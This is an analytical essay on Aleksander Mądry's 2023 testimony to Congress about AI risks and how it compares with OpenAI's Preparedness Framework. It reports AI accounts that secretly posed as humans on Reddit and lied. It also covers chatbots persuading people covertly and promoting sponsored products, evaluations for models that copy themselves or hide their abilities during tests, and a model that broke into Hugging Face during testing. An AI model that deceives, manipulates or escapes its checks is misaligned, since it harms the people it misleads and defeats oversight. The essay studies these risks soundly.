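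Another witness, Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona, had been the target of the kind of fraud Mądry described. Scammers called her and pretended to have kidnapped her daughter, whose voice she believed they had cloned. The other two witnesses were Geoffrey Cain of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit.

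The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) lists Mądry only as an MIT professor. In a footnote about his leave at OpenAI, he says he is testifying "solely in my personal capacity". The footnote matters because several of his proposals would have placed new duties on companies like OpenAI.

He was also much more specific than in March. This time he left out the supply chain, focused on how AI would change the spread of information, and proposed three kinds of technical tool and four policies.

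### Realistic, persuasive and cheap

Mądry argued that AI could now produce realistic text and photos, and would soon produce realistic videos. He said its writing was persuasive, partly because people instinctively assume that fluent language comes from a human. He also said AI was now cheap and easy enough for people with almost no technical skill to produce such content in bulk.

Scammers used to have to choose between sending a crude email to thousands of people and spending days on one victim. Mądry expected AI to remove the need to choose, because it could write a different message to each target and then carry on the conversation. This would automate "spear-phishing", the practice of tailoring a scam to a particular person. Bots that passed for human could also get through the "prove that you are human" tests that protect online forums.

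He thought a new kind of blackmail was a very real possibility. A program would take someone's photo from social media, edit it to show them in a compromising situation, and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Congress addressed part of this in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent.

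Mądry's example of personalised persuasion was an AI agent that poses as a friend on Facebook. It chats with you about sports, films or food, and now and then mentions a political opinion or recommends a product. Whoever runs it can run thousands more. He added that one person could use such bots in place of the supporters who normally make calls and write letters for a cause.

As far as he knew, this would all be legal. But since 2019 California has banned using a disguised bot to deceive people there in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

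Mądry also worried that AI companions could become addictive, especially to lonely people, by drawing on users' social media accounts. He hoped that companions would do some good too, but asked what would happen if somebody abused that much influence over so many people. He said that contracts, recorded depositions and video evidence are useful only if people can trust them, and that AI would soon let people fake any of them.

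### Better than the debaters

Mądry gave no measurements of how persuasive AI was. The best ones now come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people, many of whom took part in several conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

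| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and they still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending each one. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly.

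This supports Mądry's forecast but not his explanation of it. Slowing the AI down made it seem *more* human to the participants and much less persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell when they had heard false claims. Personalisation, which Mądry emphasised, may not matter much either. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier study of more than 42,000 people in which tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background made them little more persuasive.

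In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Such small donations are very different from votes or large gifts, but they did involve real money.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations, which Mądry's "friend" would rely on, would sustain the effect.

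### The friend who brings up politics

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to the friend. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

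Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users listen to a political argument.

Mądry's fake friend would hide its persuasion by being subtle, but being subtle also removes most of what makes AI persuasive, since a passing remark about a tax can't contain dozens of facts. The match isn't exact, however, because the friend pretends to be human, can bring up politics whenever it likes, and might keep going for years. People may also trust a friend's opinion more than a chatbot's.

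One experiment did include the pretence. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users, and that they lied readily. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The experiment shows that AI with a false identity can change minds, at least among people who have asked for counterarguments.

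The other half of Mądry's example, the product endorsements, looks more realistic. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
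| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral terms | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Again, hiding the sales pitch made it weaker, but it still worked on many people, and only 14.6% of that last group reported noticing any bias. The results probably differed from those of the political experiment because these readers wanted a recommendation and had no fixed opinion to defend. The stakes were also very low. Most people took a dollar when the researchers offered it instead of the book.

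Outside experiments, the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people to talk to the AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters and got replies from 1.7% of them. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept going for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted. The need to reach people also limits the savings. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid for access to voters, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is much less than the collapse in cost that Mądry's argument suggests.

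Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it described had gained much of a real audience, and some had used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. The report is useful evidence about crude operations, but OpenAI can report only the ones it catches, and a bot that passes as somebody's friend would be among the hardest to catch. Swarms of fake accounts like those Mądry described do exist. A watchdog group found hundreds of fake accounts that argued against restrictions on chip exports to China, though nobody has shown that they changed any minds.

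### Tools for telling what is real

Mądry warned that making his technical remedies foolproof was "not technically possible". He wanted them to create "friction" that would make abuse harder.

The first was watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content that software can detect. One paper he cited, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes a method for text. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, in a way that looks random, and nudges the model towards the green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the sorting rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word passage by a person should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, so a passage with 140 almost certainly came from the model.

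Rewriting the passage brings the count back towards 100, so Mądry expected an "arms race" between people who add watermarks and people who remove them. A watermark also works only if the developer cooperates, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can usually leave it out. Detectors that look for other traces of AI don't need the developer's help, but he thought criminals would find them easier to evade.

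Companies have adopted watermarks unevenly. Google adds them to its AI-generated images and began adding them to text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had built an accurate text watermark but was still deciding whether to use it, partly because people could defeat it by having another model reword the text.

The second remedy was a way to "immunise" photos against AI editing, which Mądry and four colleagues had published in February 2023. Many AI image editors first convert a photo into a compressed set of numbers. The group's software changes the photo's pixels too slightly for a person to see, but in a way that makes the numbers resemble those of a different picture, such as a plain grey square. The editor then produces an obviously unrealistic result. The method uses adversarial examples, a kind of attack Mądry had studied for years, as a defence.

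A person who posts an immunised photo can't update it when a better editor comes out, so the protection may not last. The researchers proposed that AI developers, not individual users, should provide the immunisation and make sure it kept working on later models. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues tested similar protections that artists use to stop AI from copying their style, and found that simple steps such as enlarging the image could defeat them.

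Mądry's third suggestion was to prove that genuine content is genuine. A camera can attach a digital signature to a photo, which is a code calculated from the photo and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and changing even one pixel makes the check fail. A group of technology and media companies has developed a common standard for signed records of this kind, and OpenAI began attaching them to its images in 2024. But a screenshot of an image normally doesn't include the record.

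He thought that once this technology was widespread, people might assume content was fake unless its origin could be verified. That would make it harder for a witness who films a crime with an old phone to be believed.

### Labels and the 2026 midterms

The simplest of Mądry's four policies was a law requiring labels on AI-generated content that consumers see. He noted that lawmakers would have to decide how much AI involvement should trigger a label, and that people might stop noticing labels if they appeared everywhere, just as they had come to ignore cookie notices on European websites. He also recognised that a label would hamper a persuasion campaign only if the people running it obeyed the law.

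China has required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, disclose deepfakes, and mark AI-generated content so software can recognise it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, though the European Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027 to add the marks. California passed a law in 2024 requiring the largest AI providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool, then postponed it to August 2026.

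Mądry anticipated the use of fake content in American political advertising, which was a good test of disclosure. His statement cites an advertisement from the same month in which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent $187 million to promote AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

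By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Some used AI only to replace stock footage, which may not need a label, but others made a candidate appear to say things they never said. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state laws.

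It's hard to find any effect on the election result. Tadepalli notes that Republicans did most of the spending and that polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This doesn't prove that the advertisements failed, because an election result has too many other causes. A video is also very different from the conversations in the experiments, because viewers can't reply to it.

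Labels may also have less effect than Mądry hoped, even when people see them. More than half of the book buyers chose a sponsored title despite the warning and the labels, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Teaching the public and checking the customers

Warnings about *how* AI persuades look more promising, which is encouraging for the "AI literacy" that Mądry wanted the government to promote. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some first read a short notice that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong, and that people can instruct them to persuade or to present only one side.

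The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling them which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally, so they apparently didn't respond by dismissing everything a chatbot says. But they read the warning immediately before the conversation, and they knew they were talking to an AI. A school lesson from years earlier might do much less against a bot that pretends to be a friend.

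Mądry also suggested using incentives or legal requirements to spread the authenticity tools, since he doubted the market would spread them on its own. The new labelling laws partly follow this approach, but they mostly deal with marking AI content rather than proving that a photo is genuine.

Mądry modeled his remaining proposal on the rules against money laundering, which require banks to find out who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. He wanted providers of sufficiently capable AI to do the same, and to send their reports to the FBI or another suitable body. This could catch a fraudster whose messages look innocent one at a time, because the provider can see thousands of them coming from one account. It would also require companies to monitor private conversations, a drawback he doesn't discuss in his statement, and it would miss anyone who runs a downloaded model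 on their own computer.

OpenAI has published reports on influence operations since 2024, so some of this monitoring already happens. Identity checks have made less progress, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed.

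## How far did his testimony anticipate his work on frontier risk at OpenAI?

Mądry's March 2023 testimony anticipated how his team at OpenAI would work better than it anticipated the dangers the team would study. He called for audits and the early detection of risks, and warned that even experts understood AI poorly. But he told the House nothing about biological weapons and was "not too worried" about killer machines, and his argument about AI supply chains is almost absent from OpenAI's rules. The closest match is a test of persuasion by a digital "friend", but this resembles an example he gave the Senate in June, when he already worked for the company.

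### Nine months in charge

OpenAI announced Mądry's appointment as head of its Preparedness team in October 2023, four months after he told the Senate about his leave. The team worked on frontier risk, the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models.

In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) explained how the company divided its safety work. The Safety Systems team dealt with misuse of OpenAI's products, and the Superalignment team was concerned with AI that might itself harm people. The Preparedness team studied what malicious people could do with AI in general and how this would change as the technology improved.

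Days before the talk, on 6 December, he had taken part in the Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Bourgon, 2023). Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Mądry gave no opinion on that. He wanted to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements", and said his team would first measure the dangers of individualised persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously.

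OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules for this work, on 18 December 2023. Mądry left the team in July 2024 to work on AI reasoning, though OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on safety. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Johannes Heidecke was in charge of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The 2023 version is therefore the best one to compare with Mądry's testimony, since the revisions mostly reflect OpenAI's later views of the framework.

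### A test for "anticipated"

It is easy to find resemblances between any two documents about AI risk, so an idea in the testimony should count as anticipating Mądry's work at OpenAI only if it was reasonably specific, appeared before he joined, and reappeared in his team's work.

The March testimony and his 2022 interview for the AI Policy Forum are early enough to count as anticipating his work at OpenAI. The June testimony isn't, because by then he could have picked up its ideas from his new colleagues. His footnote about speaking only for himself doesn't show where the ideas came from. Some were certainly older, such as those in the paper on protecting photos from AI editing, which he had co-written in February. But the June testimony's example of a fake Facebook friend was not in his March testimony.

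### What the first framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

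The Preparedness team would grade every model twice, with and without its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with the safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

If a model without safeguards could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course make a biological weapon, it would score high. If OpenAI then trained it to refuse such requests and limited access to trusted users, the model might score medium in further tests, and the company could release it. If the score stayed high, OpenAI could keep working on the model but not release it.

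The table compares these rules with what Mądry had said or published before he joined the company.

| Idea | Before OpenAI | In the 2023 framework | Anticipated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dangers early | Urged Congress to identify emerging risks proactively | Forecasts, monthly reports and tests during training | Yes, but it was a common view |
| Experts' poor understanding of AI | Warned that they did not know how unreliable it was | A continual search for unknown kinds of risk | Yes |
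| Deliberate manipulation | Studied it for years and warned Congress about it | Tests on models adapted for misuse | Yes |
| Audits and monitoring | Gave them the highest priority, with no details | Outside audits and monitoring for misuse | Yes, in outline |
| Persuasion | Mentioned disinformation and personalised phishing | One of the four categories | Partly |
| Cyberattacks | Mentioned phishing | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Barely |
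| Biological weapons | Did not mention them | Part of one of the four categories | No |
| Models that act autonomously | Was "not too worried" about a *Terminator* scenario | One of the four categories | No |
| Supply-chain failures | His most original argument | A possible warning to distribution partners | He did, but the framework hardly covers them |
| Liability | Asked who would be responsible | Nothing | He did, but the framework omits it |
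| Concentrated power | Warned that few companies would control AI | OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions | He did, but the framework omits it |

### Where the two match

One of the clearest links between his testimony and his OpenAI work is doubt about what experts know. In March, Mądry wrote that even AI experts had "a very poor understanding" of how unreliable their systems were. The framework opens with the belief that the scientific study of catastrophic risk "has fallen far short of where we need to be". In his December talk, he said the field did not have much science yet, and that anyone who claims a danger is *not* yet real should be very confident in the evidence.

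That last point affects how often a company tests a model. OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. A company that treats a model as safe until somebody proves otherwise could test it just once. Mądry's team also had to look for dangers outside the four categories. He called this principle "paranoia", and said that some risks would become visible only after large numbers of people were using a model.

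The tests resemble his earlier research. Researchers who study adversarial examples assume that somebody is looking for the one input that will break the system. The framework similarly required tests on the "worst known case", using the most effective prompts and versions of the model that the testers had trained for a particular misuse. An ordinary test could miss the danger, because a model that refuses a plain request for help with an attack may comply when the request is worded differently. Mądry had told Congress about this weakness in March.

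The framework is more specific about audits than his testimony was. Qualified, independent third parties would check the results by repeating the tests or reviewing the methods. OpenAI's advisory group would decide how often this happened, though the company's leaders or board could also request an audit. One of the framework's worked examples makes the audit conditional on finding "qualified and effective auditors". That caveat was realistic in 2023, but it left OpenAI to judge whether anyone was good enough to audit it.

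Mądry had also wanted the government to question AI companies about their work and their algorithms' objectives. His December statement and the framework partly answer such questions by explaining what OpenAI would test for and what results would make it stop. They don't explain what OpenAI trained its models to achieve, which had worried him most when he compared chatbots with social media. They also don't give the government the say in those objectives that he had asked for, although OpenAI promised to keep giving officials and outside researchers access for testing.

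### The digital friend

On persuasion, the framework's wording is especially close to Mądry's testimony. In June he had described a fake Facebook "friend", and one of the framework's sample tests measures whether long conversations with a digital "friend" change a person's political beliefs more when the friend is an AI model than when it is human. He had also warned the senators about phishing, and another sample test is whether a model can write a phishing email that gets employees to enter their passwords.

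The sample scorecard was an illustration with placeholder letters instead of results, so it doesn't show that OpenAI ran either test. Mądry was also already at OpenAI in June, so the match doesn't show that he anticipated his work there. He deserves partial credit for telling the House in March that AI could fuel "personalized, online phishing and harassment at scale", but using a long friendship to change somebody's politics is a different and more specific idea.

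The framework rated a model's persuasiveness by comparing it with people's. A model rated medium would be about as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person. One rated high would match a "country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The AI that beat champion debaters in 2026 was clearly more persuasive than a typical person, but the experiments did not show that it could sway a whole country.

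### Where they part

At the March hearing, Eric Schmidt raised the danger that AI could help create viruses. Nancy Mace raised another in her closing remarks, predicting that within five years, if not already, "AI will be programming AI". Mądry mentioned neither, although both became central to his team's work. The framework's critical level for autonomy covers a model that can do AI research without people, or survive and copy itself with very little human instruction. A model that could survive and copy itself in this way "would be very difficult" to control.

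Mądry may still have thought about such things in March. In his June statement, he listed existential risk among the subjects that others had already discussed at length, then set them all aside to concentrate on information. His answer about the *Terminator* films doesn't strictly contradict his later job either, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want somebody to check for it. But the House testimony alone gave little sign that he would soon be writing rules for models that copy themselves.

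By contrast, the testimony covers the supply chain at length and the framework covers it very little. Mądry did raise a version of the issue in his talk, when he said that people were building OpenAI's models into larger systems and that this complicated safety. The framework lists "alerting distribution partners" as one possible safeguard, and its tests on specially trained versions of a model reflect the fact that customers can change what they buy.

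But the framework grades one company's models, one at a time. A flaw that made every hiring tool reject graduates of the same high school would not fit any of the four categories. If a product failed because two suppliers' models interacted badly, tests of either model might not reveal the problem, and the framework does not cover who should pay for the damage.

The framework fits Mądry's concern about concentrated power even less well. A company can limit its own behaviour, but it can hardly write a rule that reduces its own importance. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The advisory group could not block a decision by delaying it. That is a sensible way to run a company, but it doesn't address the question Mądry had been asking in March about how much control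 such companies should have.

### Ideas that were already going around

Even the points where the framework matches the testimony are weak evidence that it grew out of the testimony. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, six days after the House hearing. With it, the company published the results of tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and influence operations, and for signs that the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI had therefore been working on versions of all four categories in the framework before Mądry testified. It presented the same four as company policy in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn.

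Other researchers had similar lists. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several organisations, including OpenAI, proposed testing models for dangerous abilities such as persuasion, hacking, weapons acquisition and self-copying. The framework acknowledges other organisations' "Responsible Scaling Policies", which also tie a developer's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic had published such a policy in September.

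OpenAI invited the public to suggest overlooked ways of misusing its models, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. About 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion by AI. One winning entry, on finding targets for blackmail and scams, resembled the blackmail scheme Mądry had described to the Senate. Another described setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. In March Mądry had also worried that AI might destabilise finance, though by accident rather than through misuse.

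The framework also had many contributors. Mądry said in his talk that "the whole company took part in shaping" the section on governance, and the document lists no authors. His influence is probably clearest in the testing methods, which suit somebody who had spent years deliberately making models fail. OpenAI may well have hired him for that experience. If so, his research explains both the testimony and the job, even if neither influenced the other.

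### What OpenAI kept and dropped

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It lists five others, including nuclear threats and models that hide their abilities during tests, as subjects for further research. Persuasion is in neither group.

At the March hearing, people other than Mądry raised all three of the dangers that OpenAI now tracks. Schmidt brought up viruses, Tim Burchett asked Schmidt about AI-generated cyberattacks, and Mace talked about AI programming AI. OpenAI no longer tracks the category closest to Mądry's own testimony.

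OpenAI's models were becoming more persuasive at the time, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent ones had already reached the medium level. OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion because the risk did not meet its new criteria, which required a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its products.

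The last of the five criteria rules out much of what Mądry had feared. He told Mace that he was worried about something "mundane" but "very, very corrosive". If people gradually stop believing what they read, the harm may never be severe and immediate at any one time, and it may not be possible to prove that it is irreversible. OpenAI argued that many of these problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on standards that show where content came from, a kind of technology Mądry had recommended to the Senate.

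There is a good case for the narrower list. A team that has to prevent mass deaths can lose focus if it also has to measure every harm to public debate, and evidence from 2026 suggests that covert political persuasion works poorly. But in its first framework, OpenAI warned that a critical level of persuasion could be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds severe enough to include. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks, although he added that other companies were doing some of the things he criticised.

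OpenAI also changed its rules for release. It no longer needed to bring a dangerous model's score down to medium, only to add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This rule relies more on the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient. Fortune reported that OpenAI might also relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. If he was right, OpenAI had weakened one of the few parts of the framework that dealt with changes made further down the supply chain.

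The framework's most important test so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point while it worked out further protections (Fortune, 2026), and the company paused work on Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to a model.

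Part of the rule dates from Mądry's time. The 2023 framework already had a critical level for cyberattacks, with two definitions. One survived almost word for word and covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The other became easier to meet, because in 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but by 2025 "many hardened real-world critical systems" were enough. OpenAI's description of Astra follows the newer wording, so Astra might not have counted under the original.

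In a second event that summer, a model broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Mądry had warned that experts understood their own systems poorly, and his warning applied to the company he had joined. OpenAI now runs software that checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The software adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, and OpenAI requires it when training its most capable models by trial and error.

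OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured evidence about safety before the company continued any training of its most advanced models. The paper compared this evidence with the detailed safety arguments that engineers make in aviation and nuclear power, and admitted that it would be hard to make equally rigorous arguments for AI. Mądry had described a similar problem in March, when he wrote that AI systems came without performance guarantees. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

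The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, Mądry's old team, at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people were responsible for different dangers. Mądry's original team was also responsible for bringing everything together in one monthly report for the company's leaders and board.

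### Warning about big tech, then joining it

In March, Mądry told Congress that the government could not "abdicate AI to the big tech". About three months later he was working for OpenAI, whose model he had used as his main example. The obvious criticism is that Congress had found an expert who understood these systems and was independent of the companies that made them, and then one of those companies hired him.

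There is no evidence that he already had the OpenAI job in mind when he testified, which would be a more serious worry. The disclosure form he signed in March asked about positions he held, not jobs he was discussing, so it would not necessarily have shown whether he did. But little in his testimony helped OpenAI. He used ChatGPT's mistakes as examples and warned that the economy might come to depend too heavily on models like GPT.

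In June he disclosed the new job, though only in a footnote, and proposed that AI providers identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Such rules would have cost OpenAI money, but they might have hurt smaller competitors more, because a large company can spread the cost of checking customers over more revenue. The proposal is therefore weak evidence about his loyalties.

Mądry's December statement to the Senate forum, by contrast, describes OpenAI's voluntary measures and does not ask Congress to do anything. In March he had worried about companies "driven by profit", whereas now he assured the senators that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". He was openly speaking for the company, so the statement isn't good evidence that he had changed his mind. But the public had lost a witness who could freely ask whether OpenAI had too much power, since its head of Preparedness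 could hardly do so.

Three days later, after his talk, an audience member raised a version of this criticism with him in person, pointing out that everyone in the group advising OpenAI on safety would work for OpenAI, and that people who take jobs there are not a random sample. Mądry replied that the group was there to guide internal decisions, that outsiders could contribute in other ways, and that the company was trying to build a community of independent testers and auditors. He was frank in agreeing that people with similar experiences are prone to groupthink, which he said he disliked, but his answer left the decisions with insiders.

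The best argument for Mądry's move to OpenAI is that it gave him access to its models. At the March hearing, Schmidt told the members that Mądry could describe working at a university without access to the big language models. A professor could study ChatGPT by sending it questions, like any other customer. The framework called for tests on models still in training and on versions with no safeguards. In 2023 very few people outside the leading companies could have run such tests, and an outsider who found something alarming could not have stopped a release. Mądry helped write rules that might stop one, and in 2026 a later version of those rules interrupted work on Astra.

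A company can change the rules an employee writes. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to work on controlling very advanced AI, but in May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team, which led that work. It reassigned Mądry that July and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in spring 2025. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each decision, but people outside the company had no vote on any of them, a situation much like the one Mądry had warned Congress about.

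The law now gives outsiders a little more basis for judging OpenAI's practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how those practices fit California's law on transparency in frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, but governments had begun to ask some of the questions that Mądry wanted Congress to ask.

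In a pilot described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI also lets four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from a secure site at the company. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of results. An embedded assessor can have more access than Mądry had as a professor and more independence than he had as an employee. The arrangement resembles the suggestion, made to a federal agency, that AI regulators copy the New York Federal Reserve, which has teams inside the big banks. Unlike OpenAI, however, the banks don't choose who supervises them.
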